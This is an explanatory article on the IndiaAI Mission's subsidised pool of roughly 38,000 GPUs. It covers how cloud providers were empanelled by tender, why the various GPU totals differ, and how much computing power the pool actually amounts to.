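# The IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs: India's subsidised AI computing pool

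## What did the minister announce, and what is the IndiaAI Mission?

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's five-year national programme for artificial intelligence (AI). Its budget is ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees), which The Daily Star's *India AI mission* (2024) converted to US$1.2 billion when the scheme began. The Mission's biggest component is a shared pool of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. Private cloud companies own the chips and rent them to approved Indian users at prices set by tender, and the government pays part of the bill.

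On 25 March 2026 Jitin Prasada, minister of state at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's Parliament, how large the pool had become. By the account of the news agency IANS, the Mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, which means that companies had offered them to the pool, not that the state had bought them. Startups and academics could rent them for around ₹65 per GPU per hour. Prasada also said that the Mission had approved 190 projects:

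| Who runs the project | Projects | Share of the 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Government entities | 78 | 41% |
| Startups and small firms | 46 | 24% |
| Early-stage startups | 30 | 16% |
| Academics and researchers | 27 | 14% |
| Students | 5 | 3% |
| Early-stage researchers | 4 | 2% |

Government bodies are the largest single group, which is a little surprising because the ministry's statement that day described the GPUs as for "Indian start-ups and academia". The two kinds of startup together have 76 projects, slightly fewer than government bodies. Students and early-stage researchers together have nine. These figures count projects regardless of how much computing each uses, so a student's experiment on one chip counts the same as a company's language model on a thousand. By August 2026, the total had risen to 237 projects with access to the subsidised computing, according to the Press Information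 Bureau, the government's press office.

Prasada gave the figures in a written reply to a member's question, the state broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). Published accounts don't include the question, but the member probably asked about India's ability to make this kind of hardware at home. According to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*, the minister also discussed the processors that India is designing for itself and ten semiconductor plants that the government has approved. The ministry acknowledged in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* (2026) that GPUs "are primarily manufactured in one country", but did not name the country. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

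Prasada had already told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, on 13 March that the pool had 38,231 GPUs, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity jumps 4-fold since 2020 to 1,500 MW*. The Press Information Bureau had put the figure at 38,000 in December 2025, so the total had barely changed in three months. By June 2026 it had passed 45,000.

### What a GPU does, and why access to one matters

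An ordinary computer processor has a modest number of powerful cores that work quickly through many kinds of instructions. A GPU has thousands of simpler cores that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires much the same calculation for every dot on the screen. AI uses similarly repetitive arithmetic. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers arranged in tables, and a computer produces an answer by multiplying the input by one table after another. Most of the multiplications within a table don't depend on each other, so a chip that can do thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than one that does them one at a time.

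Developers need this arithmetic at two stages, training and inference. Training builds the model. The computer predicts the next word in a stretch of text, compares its guess with the real word and adjusts the model's numbers slightly, then repeats this over billions or trillions of words. A single GPU would need centuries to train a large language model and couldn't fit the model in its memory, so developers link thousands of GPUs and run them for weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. One answer takes very little computing, and a small model can run on a single chip, but the total keeps growing for as long as people use the service, and grows faster with more users. In a statement reprinted in FintechBizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases*, the Indian government says that its developers need large-scale computing for both stages.

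Training a big model requires GPUs that are available together, in one place, with fast connections between them. Ten thousand chips spread across a dozen data centres can serve many small users but are of little help to a company that wants to train one such model.

GPUs are also expensive, and Business Standard (2026) describes them as concentrated among a handful of global technology companies. A university group with a good idea and good data may be unable to test the idea at a useful scale. Some Indian politicians see this as the main obstacle to the country's AI ambitions. Raghav Chadha, a member of the Rajya Sabha, told the house that the biggest constraint was computing resources, particularly GPUs, rather than money or talent, according to The Free Press Journal's *GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion*. Much of the argument over the Mission is about whether he is right,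 because a government that thought talent or data was scarcer would have spent its money differently.

The pool prices and allots its chips by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. A team that rents eight GPUs for a week uses 1,344 GPU-hours. At ₹65 each, it would pay ₹87,360, a little less than one lakh (100,000) rupees. A company that trains a model on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU-hours, which would cost ₹4.68 crore (₹46.8 million) at the same rate. The second figure is only a rough guide because the ₹65 average excludes certain high-end GPUs, as MeitY explained in another reply to the Parliament of India. A company training a large model would most want those chips.

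### The Mission and its seven pillars

The Union Cabinet, chaired by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, approved the Mission on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore. MeitY runs it through IndiaAI, a division of the state-owned Digital India Corporation. The announcement on the prime minister's website (PMINDIA), *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, set a target of "10,000 or more" GPUs, which the state would build up in partnership with private companies. It did not specify a type of chip, so an old GPU and a new one would count equally towards the target.

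Computing is one of the mission's seven components, which the government calls pillars. It has the largest share of the funding, about 44%, based on the allocations in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), Prasada's December 2024 reply to the Rajya Sabha.

- IndiaAI Compute Capacity supplies the GPUs. The Cabinet also wanted it to include a marketplace where developers could find AI services and ready-trained models.
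- The IndiaAI Innovation Centre was to develop Indian "large multimodal models", which handle images or sound as well as text, along with models for particular sectors. MeitY has since renamed this pillar: a list of allocations that it gave to the Parliament of India in March 2026 has "Foundation Model" in its place, with the same sum beside it. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own uses.
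- The IndiaAI Datasets Platform collects non-personal data for startups and researchers to train models on. It opened in March 2025 under the name AIKosha, and by February 2026 it held 7,541 datasets and 273 models, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026).
- The IndiaAI Application Development Initiative supports AI tools for problems that ministries, state governments and other institutions put forward. Its first open competition, in August 2024, covered health care, farming, governance, climate and disasters, and learning disabilities, and drew 900 applications.
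- IndiaAI FutureSkills pays for fellowships and for teaching laboratories outside the biggest cities.
- IndiaAI Startup Financing is meant to carry AI startups from the first idea to a commercial product. In December 2024, nine months after the Cabinet's approval, MeitY was still consulting on how the scheme should work.
- Safe & Trusted AI funds research on guardrails. The first eight projects included work on making a trained model forget particular data, reducing bias in health-care systems and auditing algorithms. Its allocation is ₹20.46 crore, about a fifth of one per cent of the Mission's budget.

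The government also told Parliament about some of these pillars on 25 March 2026. IANS reported that the Mission was supporting 12 organisations and consortia to build foundation models, had identified 30 applications in fields such as farming and health, and had 13 projects on responsible AI under way. It was also supporting 500 doctoral scholars, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, and had set up 27 laboratories. The ministry published a separate release on foundation models that day, and IANS seems to have combined two replies, so some of these details may not come from the answer that contained the GPU count.

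The computing pillar took a year to open. MeitY invited cloud companies to apply in August 2024, and 19 had submitted bids by the deadline in late November. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, launched the compute portal, the website through which users apply for GPU-hours, on 6 March 2025. It had more than 18,000 GPUs on offer at launch, already above the Cabinet's target, according to The Week's *Ashwini Vaishnaw launches IndiaAI compute portal dataset platform AIKosha other initiatives* (2025). MeitY later told Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the Mission's budget had been cut because its initial phase was spent setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, according to the committee's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026).

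If all 190 projects were approved after the portal launched, approvals averaged between three and four a week over its first year. The number of GPUs grew much faster relative to its target, but companies can add thousands of chips to the pool with one successful bid, whereas each project needs a user with a plan and an official to approve it.

### What the government wanted

The official documents describe two aims, the first of which is wider access to computing power. In *Democratising AI in India*, the Press Information Bureau argues that scarce computing power had confined AI development to a few large institutions, and that shared, subsidised GPUs remove this barrier. It puts the ₹65 rate at nearly a third of the global average cost. In another document from February 2026, the Bureau contrasts India with countries where a few corporations hold the advanced infrastructure and so shape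 "who gets to innovate". The government had in mind users who could not afford to rent GPUs in quantity from the global cloud companies, such as small firms and doctoral students.

The list of intended users has widened. The Cabinet's 2024 text described the computing pillar as serving startups and researchers. When the portal opened a year later, the list also included government departments, and a year after that, they and other public bodies had more projects than any other group. Public bodies may well have good uses for the chips (a translation service for farmers needs GPUs whoever runs it), but the government made its case on behalf of outsiders without means, and government departments don't fit that description.

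The second aim is for India to have its own AI models. In the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), the Cabinet spoke of "tech sovereignty", and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state, presented the Mission as a way to make India "a force shaping the future of AI". Language is the most practical part of this aim. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and hundreds of millions of Indians do not use English, which dominates the training text of the leading American models. The government wants models trained on Indian data and languages, so that a farmer or a patient can use a public service by speaking to it. It already runs a translation platform, Bhashini, which supports more than 36 languages. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* also describes the foundation-model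 pillar as a means to "sovereign AI capabilities" and to models that suit Indian uses.

Wide access requires many small allotments of GPUs, which need not be the newest, while a national language model requires a few very large allotments of the best chips in the pool for months at a time. The government has announced a single total of 38,231 GPUs for both aims. Neither that figure nor the count of 190 projects shows how the computing is divided between them.

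## What does it mean that a GPU has been "onboarded"?

Cloud companies already had some of the 38,231 GPUs in Prasada's reply running in data centres when they offered them to the pool, but had yet to buy others. In July 2025, MeitY told the Lok Sabha that the Mission had onboarded 34,381 GPUs from 14 companies (Bose, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*). Five weeks earlier, the companies had installed only about 17,300.

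### From the tender to the compute portal

MeitY already had its own small AI computer, AIRAWAT, with 320 Nvidia GPUs. For the Mission, it chose to admit cloud companies to a list of suppliers rather than buy more GPUs. Officials call this step empanelment.

IndiaAI published its request for empanelment on 16 August 2024. A company had to make at least 1,000 "AI compute units" available within six months of signing an agreement, according to Rediff Money's *India AI Mission Invites Bids for AI Infrastructure Providers* (2024). The units could be GPUs or other AI chips above a minimum speed. More than 50 companies attended a meeting about the terms that month. IndiaAI then amended the terms and moved the deadline from early September to 28 November, according to its *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services*.

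Each of the 19 bidders submitted a technical proposal and a separate price bid. Officials read the technical proposals first, invited 13 companies to give presentations and passed ten of them. They opened those ten companies' price bids on 22 January 2025 and left the other nine sealed. MeitY published the lowest prices eight days later in *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

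The companies bid separately in 30 categories, each covering a particular chip in a particular configuration, such as a single Nvidia H100 or a machine with eight of them. The lowest bid in each category became its L1 rate. The company that bid it joined the list first for that category, and any other qualified bidder could join by agreeing to charge the same price. IndiaAI sent letters of intent on 7 February and gave the companies until 12 February to decide whether to match the L1 rates, according to CIO Insider's *IT Ministry Issues Letters of Intent to Bidders* (2025).

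The lowest bidder also gets orders first. If it can't fill one, the order passes to the next lowest bidder, as Convergence Now reported from the tender terms. Sunil Gupta, chief executive of the data-centre company Yotta, said Yotta could offer its 8,192 H100 chips once users had taken the 700 committed by E2E Networks, a smaller rival that had bid the lowest price for the H100.

This rule lets companies with few chips set the price for companies with many. Yotta offered 9,216 GPUs in the first round, about half the total, but did not have the lowest bid in any category. In the second round, Cyfuture, a small provider with 80 GPUs running that June, was the lowest bidder in every category it entered. A small company loses little by bidding low because it has few chips to rent out at that price, but a large one must accept the price on thousands of chips or stay out of the category.

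The letter of intent also started a six-month deadline for installing the chips, which ended on 7 August 2025 for the first round. Each company then had to connect its systems to the compute portal through a software link called an application programming interface (API). Yotta, E2E and NxtGen were the first to do so. A company stays on the list for 36 months, with a possible 12-month extension.

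In February 2025, IndiaAI opened the tender to new bids every quarter. Each new bid had to be at or below the existing L1 (lowest) rate, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). The lowest hourly price for one common version of the H100 fell from ₹170 in the first round to ₹153 in the second. IndiaAI also asked companies from earlier rounds to match the new, lower rates, according to *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*, published by India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI).

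### Who owns the chips, and who pays when they are idle

The state owns none of the 38,231 GPUs. The bid document stated that the invitation was not an offer to enter into a procurement agreement. It also stated that IndiaAI would pay only for services that approved users had used, and only up to the approved subsidy. Users pay the rest directly to the company, according to IndiaAI's guidance on the portal.

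The Mission therefore pays nothing for an idle GPU. Its owner earns nothing from the pool but still has to pay for the chip, the building and any loan, while the chip loses value as faster ones come out. When Yotta joined, Gupta said in Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission* that the government had chosen to let providers "take on the investment risks" instead of buying GPUs and building data centres itself.

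This arrangement is cheap and fairly sensible for the government, which avoids a huge purchase of hardware that may be out of date in a few years and pays only when somebody uses a chip. But it also means the government can raise the headline count at almost no cost. The independent tracking site veda.ng points out that when use lags, providers are left with idle equipment while the government can still announce the same number of GPUs.

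Bidders in the fourth round have since complained that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. In October 2026, officials told Business Standard that the government would probably encourage providers to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world, because Indian demand was too low (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the state would also buy five years of GPU time in advance, which would leave taxpayers bearing much of the cost if those chips sit idle.

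The company on the list doesn't always own the GPUs, because some bidders resell capacity from American cloud companies. Vensysco and Locuz are partners of Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*, and a table of providers on the compute portal lists Google Cloud as the company behind both Ishan Infotech and Sify. These chips are probably less likely to sit idle, since Google or Amazon can rent them to another customer.

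### How the count reached 38,231

| When | Total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | 18,693 | Everything that the ten qualified first-round bidders offered |
| 21 March 2025 | 14,517 | First-round GPUs offered at L1 rates |
| 30 May 2025 | 34,333 | 18,417 "existing" GPUs plus 15,916 from the second round |
| July 2025 | 34,381 | GPUs "onboarded" from 14 providers |
| By March 2026 | 38,231 | The July total plus 3,850 from the third round |

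The first round produced three different totals. Ten bidders offered 18,693 GPUs, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), its reply to the Rajya Sabha that February. After the bidders decided which L1 rates to match, the number fell to about 14,000, an official told Agrawal (2025) in *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs*. In March, MeitY gave the exact figure as 14,517. But two weeks earlier the government had opened the portal with "more than 18,000" GPUs, and in May it put the existing stock at 18,417, exactly 3,900 more than the March figure. MeitY has not explained the difference. Some companies may have agreed to match the prices late, or MeitY may have gone back to counting offers that did not match them.

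Seven companies offered about 18,000 GPUs in the second round, according to *All seven bidders clear technical evaluation stage*. MeitY added 15,916 of them to the total (MeitY, *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs*, 2025). Yotta supplied 8,192, just over half of that number. Three of the seven companies (Cyfuture, Ishan and Sify) had bid in the first round but had not got through the technical stage. These three and Netmagic, a newcomer, brought the number of providers to 14.

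The third round added chips but no new companies. It also brought in the first of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for AI as an alternative to GPUs. Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI's chief executive, gave a breakdown in telecomlive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster*:

- Locuz added 1,300 Nvidia H100s.
- Sify added 1,000 TPUs, 800 Nvidia H200s and 700 Nvidia L4s.
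- Ishan added 50 TPUs.

These add up to 3,850, so that figure already includes the 1,050 TPUs. Adding 3,850 to July's 34,381 gives the 38,231 that Prasada reported, which means his total of "GPUs" includes at least 1,050 chips that are not GPUs.

At the end of May 2025, officials expected this round to bring the pool to about 46,000 GPUs by 10 June, according to *India Likely to Possess 46K GPUs in a Fortnight* (Aryan, 2025). That would have required nearly 12,000 new chips, three times as many as the round added.

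### How many of the chips were installed?

MeitY told the Rajya Sabha in February 2025 that 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs on offer were installed and ready for use. On 30 May, Vaishnaw said that more than 18,000 first-round GPUs "have already been deployed and are being used", in remarks that Swarajya published.

When Singh and the providers met on 16 June to review progress, the companies had installed a little over 17,300 GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*, which drew on reporting by The Economic Times. This was about half of the 34,333 in the first two rounds. The second round's results were only two weeks old, which excuses much of the gap. But 17,300 is also fewer than the number of first-round GPUs that the minister had described as deployed.

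Progress varied a great deal between companies:

- E2E said that it had made all of its 1,256 GPUs available on the first day, and that it was the only provider to have done so.
- Yotta had installed about half of its GPUs and was waiting for the rest.
- NxtGen had installed 51% and expected the others by the end of June.
- Cyfuture had 80 of its 1,184 running, and its chief executive expected to have the others within three to four months.
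- Jio Platforms, part of the Reliance group, had installed none. It was still buying 752 Nvidia H200s and 268 AMD chips.
- CtrlS had shown IndiaAI its purchase orders but had not confirmed that it had installed anything.

Jio and CtrlS were behind the other first-round companies but had not broken their agreements. When IndiaAI raised the delay at the meeting, they replied that they had until 7 August. CtrlS claimed that it had connected to the portal, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*, but Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reported that it had not started.

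In February, according to CIO Insider, Gupta put Yotta's "ready capacity" at over 10,000 GPUs and said that the Mission could have many of them almost at once. But in June, Yotta had installed only 1,504 of the 4,096 H100s meant for Sarvam AI, the startup the government chose to build a national language model. The other 2,592 were due to arrive by 10 July. Yotta may have rented its existing chips to other customers in the meantime, or "ready capacity" may have included chips on order. Either way, MeitY's February figure for installed GPUs did not reliably indicate how many Sarvam, the Mission's largest user, could get that summer.

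No later count of installed GPUs seems to be public. In 2026, the government said it had "empanelled" more than 38,000 GPUs in data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. The installed number was probably well above 17,300 by the time of Prasada's reply in March 2026, because the first-round deadline had long passed and the second-round companies had had more than nine months, but how close it was to 38,231 is unknown.

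### The main providers

An undated table on IndiaAI's compute portal is the best guide to who supplies the pool. It covers 14 companies and 45,081 chips, more than the mission's figure of 38,000.

| Provider | Chips | Share | Cloud behind the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta Data Services | 17,408 | 39% | Its own |
| Ishan Infotech | 5,552 | 12% | Google Cloud |
| Locuz Enterprise Solutions | 4,400 | 10% | AWS partner |
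| Sify Digital Services | 3,504 | 8% | Google Cloud |
| E2E Networks | 3,401 | 8% | Its own |
| Vensysco Technologies | 2,400 | 5% | AWS partner |
| Eight others | 8,416 | 19% | Various |

The pool depends more on Yotta, part of the Hiranandani property group, than on any other company. Yotta's 17,408 chips all date from the first two rounds, so they made up about 46% of the 38,231 that Prasada announced. A late shipment to Yotta's data centres can therefore delay a large part of the national pool, as Sarvam found in 2025.

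The biggest names in Indian business have contributed much less. Jio has 1,000 chips in the table, and Tata Communications has 1,060. Seven of the 14 providers have between 1,000 and 1,080, just enough to meet the tender's minimum. This looks like caution, since a company unsure of demand could join with the minimum and add more later. Gupta said in February 2025 that providers could use the quarterly rounds to do this.

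### Why other totals circulate

The figure of 45,000 (45,081 before rounding) comes from the same table. It is 6,850 higher than Prasada's total of 38,231, and two companies account for nearly all of the difference. Ishan's stock of Google TPUs went from 50 to 4,548, and E2E added 2,048 Nvidia H200s. About two thirds of the growth is therefore in TPUs, which are not strictly GPUs. The list of companies has also grown. The government counted 15 providers in August 2026, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

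The Economic Times reported a lower figure, 33,099, from a letter IndiaAI sent to the providers. This is the number of GPUs the providers had "committed". The letter also gave much smaller numbers for the GPUs IndiaAI had assigned to users and the GPUs users were running. MeitY has not published the letter or explained why the committed total is about 5,000 below the onboarded one. The figure "about 40,000" is presumably 38,231 rounded up.

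The highest total, 62,000, is best read as a target because it includes chips that the government was still trying to get. At a summit in February 2026, Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks" beyond the existing 38,000, according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026). A later report, *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, raised the addition to 24,000 and described it as complete, bringing the total to 62,000. But in October 2026 officials were still describing a bidding round that would bring in 10,000 GPUs, and the provider table shows only 45,081.

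## How much computing power do 38,231 GPUs amount to?

If the providers have installed every chip on the list, the 38,231 chips have about as much computing power as 45,000 Nvidia H100s, the GPU that most leading AI developers relied on in 2023 and 2024. On more cautious assumptions, the figure is about 23,500. No user could use either amount on a single model, because 14 companies supply the chips and keep them in separate clusters.

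### Which chips are in the pool

MeitY does not seem to have published a breakdown of the 38,231 GPUs by type. In January and May 2025 it named the types on offer and their prices, but not how many of each. The first useful count covers only the opening round of the tender, in which companies offered 18,693 chips. Business Standard reported that 12,896 of them were H100s and 1,480 were H200s, a later version with more memory. Together these make up 77% of the chips offered in that round. The others included the MI300X and MI325X from AMD, Nvidia's American rival.

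The compute portal's table of providers is more useful because it lists each company's chips by type. It covers the larger total of 45,081 chips, but subtracting the later additions from Ishan (4,498 TPUs) and E2E (2,048 H200s) leaves 38,535, only 304 more than Prasada announced. The estimate below should therefore be close to the mix in March 2026.

| Chip | Number | Memory per chip | Speed (H100 = 1) |
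|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,496 | 80 GB | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 180 GB | 2.28 |
| Nvidia H200 | 5,868 | 141 GB | 1.00 |
| Nvidia L40S | 1,973 | 48 GB | 0.37 |
| Nvidia L4 | 1,608 | 24 GB | 0.12 |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 1,224 | 192 or 256 GB | 1.32 |
| AWS Inferentia2 and Trainium | 1,200 | 32 GB | 0.19 |
| Google Trillium TPU | 1,050 | 32 GB | 0.93 |
| Nvidia A100 | 676 | 40 or 80 GB | 0.32 |
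| Intel Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 | 248 | 96 or 128 GB | 0.44 or 1.86 |
| Unexplained difference | −304 | | |
| **Total** | **38,231** | | |

The speeds are the manufacturers' peak rates for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Nvidia makes about 90% of the chips. Its H100, H200 and B200, which developers use to train large models, make up 80% of the pool.

### Why a headcount misleads

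The official total counts every chip equally, regardless of its speed. A B200 does nearly 19 times as much arithmetic per second as an L4. Sify's 1,000 L4s count as 1,000 GPUs in the provider table, but together they have only about as much computing power as 120 H100s.

Memory matters as well as speed. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with 70 billion of them takes up 140 GB at 16-bit precision. Holding it takes two H100s or at least six L4s. Training needs far more memory than inference, because the computer also stores the latest adjustments and a running record of earlier ones. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB for the same model, which would fill 14 H100s and leave no room for intermediate results.

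IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a guide for people applying to the portal, recommends the L4 for detecting signatures, translating text and running small language models, and the L40S for verifying faces and running medium-sized ones. It suggests a server with eight H100s or eight MI300Xs for training a foundation model of 70 to 100 billion parameters. A single H100 server of this kind has 640 GB of memory, too little to train a 70-billion-parameter model by the usual method, so IndiaAI presumably expects users to link several.

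The same guide recommends the SXM version of the H100 for training foundation models. It recommends servers with eight of the PCIe version, which plugs into a standard slot, for lighter work such as training speech recognition or running several copies of a model side by side. The PCIe version is about a quarter slower and has weaker links to neighbouring chips. The provider table puts both versions in one column, so it doesn't show how many of the 16,496 H100s are the kind that a large training run needs.

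This may explain a complaint by Omprakash Subbarao, who runs FSID CORE, the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science (IISc). *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports that he considers a major portion of the available GPUs better suited to inference than to training frontier models. The chip types alone don't support this, since those most clearly meant for inference (the L4, the L40S and Amazon's Inferentia2) make up only about 11% of the pool. His case would be stronger if many of the H100s are PCIe cards or sit in clusters too small for a frontier model. He may also have meant the chips that researchers can actually get, which could be a poorer selection than the chips on the list.

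Official figures for computing speed also need care. Speed is usually measured in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second. One petaFLOPS is a million billion operations per second, and one exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS. MeitY rates AIRAWAT, its own machine with 320 Nvidia A100s, at 200 "AI petaflops", or 0.625 petaFLOPS per chip. That matches the A100's 16-bit rate "including sparsity" in IIT Madras' *Technical Specification for GPU Cluster*. Sparsity lets the chip skip half the multiplications because the developer has set half of the model's numbers to zero, but developers seldom train large models this way. Without sparsity, an A100 reaches 0.312 petaFLOPS and AIRAWAT about 100. The calculations below leave sparsity out.

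### Converting the pool to H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. A B200 counts as 2.28 H100-equivalents and an L4 as 0.12. The fastest version of the H100 has a peak speed of 0.989 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so the 12,896 H100s in the first round come to 12,754 petaFLOPS, or about 12.8 exaFLOPS. An H200 has more memory but the same peak speed, so the 1,480 H200s raise the total to 14.2 exaFLOPS.

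For the whole pool, the number of each chip in the table is multiplied by its speed:

- The H100s and H200s together give about 22,400 H100-equivalents.
- The 8,192 B200s give about 18,600.
- All the other chips, about 8,000 of them, give only 4,200.

The sum is about 45,200 H100-equivalents. If the 304 chips in the unexplained difference were H100s, subtracting them leaves 44,900. The pool therefore has more computing power than 38,231 H100s would, entirely because of the B200s, which make up 21% of the chips and 41% of the computing power.

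Two of the assumptions behind this figure are generous: that every H100 and H200 is the fastest version, and that all 8,192 B200s are installed. Yotta won the right to supply all the B200s in the second round, according to Indian Infrastructure, but there is no public count of how many it has installed. The table below shows how much each assumption matters. In the rows for slower versions, all the H100s outside Yotta are PCIe cards and all the H200s are the NVL version, which is surely too pessimistic.

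| Assumption | H100-equivalents | ExaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip installed, fastest versions | 44,900 | 44 |
| Every chip installed, slower versions | 42,100 | 42 |
| No B200s, fastest versions | 26,300 | 26 |
| No B200s, slower versions | 23,500 | 23 |

The B200s affect the total far more than the choice of version does. The true total could be lower than even the lowest figure, which assumes that the providers have installed all the other chips. Under the first row's assumptions, Yotta supplies about 60% of the pool's computing power with 46% of its chips.

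The larger pool of 45,081 chips would come to about 51,500 H100-equivalents. Computing power rose by about 15%, less than the 18% rise in the number of chips, because most of the new chips were TPUs, each slightly slower than an H100.

All these figures are peak rates, which chips don't sustain because they spend much of their time waiting for data. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024, it got about 40% of their peak rate. A less experienced team would probably get less.

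### Why the pool cannot work as one machine

During training, each group of GPUs usually holds a copy of the model and works through a different part of the text. After every step, the groups average their adjustments and start the next step from the same updated model, so they all have to wait for the slowest group.

This is why the connections between GPUs matter. Each of the eight GPUs in an H100 server at IISc can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with the others in the same server, according to IISc's *NVIDIA DGX-H100 CLUSTER*. Data travels to other servers through network cards using InfiniBand, a fast type of connection for supercomputers. Each card carries up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, one-eighteenth of the speed inside the server. The Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur uses the same 400-gigabit links for its H100 servers and has added shared storage that can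 feed data to all of them, according to its *DGX AI Cluster*.

Connections between cities are much slower. If two data centres, one in Mumbai and one in Noida, jointly trained a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustments from each step would take up 140 GB at 16-bit precision. The eight InfiniBand cards on one server could send that in about a third of a second, but a 100-gigabit line between the cities would need 11 seconds. The calculations for each step might take only about four seconds on 4,096 H100s, if the step covered 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the chips ran at 40% of their peak. The GPUs would then spend nearly three times as long waiting as calculating.

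A model can be trained on chips that are far apart. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, using its own high-speed network. In 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents by exchanging adjustments much less often. But Google controlled all its sites and used one kind of chip, and Prime Intellect's model was small. The Indian pool belongs to rival companies, and its chips come from five makers with different software. Somebody would have to build the connections, adapt the code and persuade the companies to reserve their GPUs for the same months. The Mission has no obvious way to do this, and it isn't clear that it should try.

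The largest cluster a user can rent is a better guide than the total to what the pool can train. Yotta offers 8,192 H100s, four times as many as any other provider. A Yotta system in Mumbai ranked 35th in the world in November 2026, according to *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited*, a listing by TOP500, which ranks supercomputers. The system connects H100s with 400-gigabit InfiniBand, which makes it suitable for large training runs. The listing gives 294,336 processor cores, which works out at 2,016 GPUs in 252 servers. Yotta may have tested only part of its cluster, and TOP500 does not record whether these GPUs belong to the pool. But this system is the largest Yotta cluster with a published test result, and it is about half the size of the 4,096-GPU allotment the government promised to Sarvam.

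After Yotta, these providers have the largest blocks of a single training chip:

- Ishan has 4,548 Google TPUs, but it added all except 50 of them after the March announcement.
- E2E has 2,304 H200s, of which 2,048 are also later additions.
- Locuz has 2,100 H200s and 2,000 H100s.
- Vensysco has 2,000 H100s.

Ishan resells Google's computing, and Locuz and Vensysco resell Amazon's, so their chips may not all be in one cluster either. The smaller providers have much less. Cyfuture's 1,232 chips are of seven types, with at most 400 of each. NxtGen has 512 H200s and 512 MI325Xs, but only 40 H100s.

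The government has sometimes compared the pool with the GPUs used by a single AI developer. In March 2025, the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Revolution* (2025) put the first round's 18,693 GPUs at nine times the number the Chinese company DeepSeek had and two thirds of the number behind ChatGPT. DeepSeek had reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China, and nine times 2,048 is about 18,400. This comparison overstates the Indian pool, because DeepSeek's chips worked together on one model, while the Indian figure was the sum of ten companies' offers. The comparison with ChatGPT probably understates it. That comparison seems to rest on a 2023 estimate that OpenAI would need about 30,000 A100s, and an A100 has less than a third of the speed of an H100.

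This matters little to a user who needs eight GPUs for a week. Most Indian startups do not train large models from scratch. Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer of the IT company Judge Group India, told Singh that his company mainly uses GPUs for inference and for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a particular task. Separate clusters suit such users, and competition between providers probably helps them.

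### How the pool compares with company clusters

The largest AI companies have single clusters much bigger than India's entire pool. In July 2025, Elon Musk said his company xAI was training its Grok models on 230,000 GPUs in one cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. About 200,000 of them were H100s and H200s, and the rest were newer and faster. Even if each GPU counted as one H100, the cluster would have about five times the computing power of the highest estimate for India's pool. xAI reached that size eight months before Prasada's announcement, and xAI and its competitors have kept building since.

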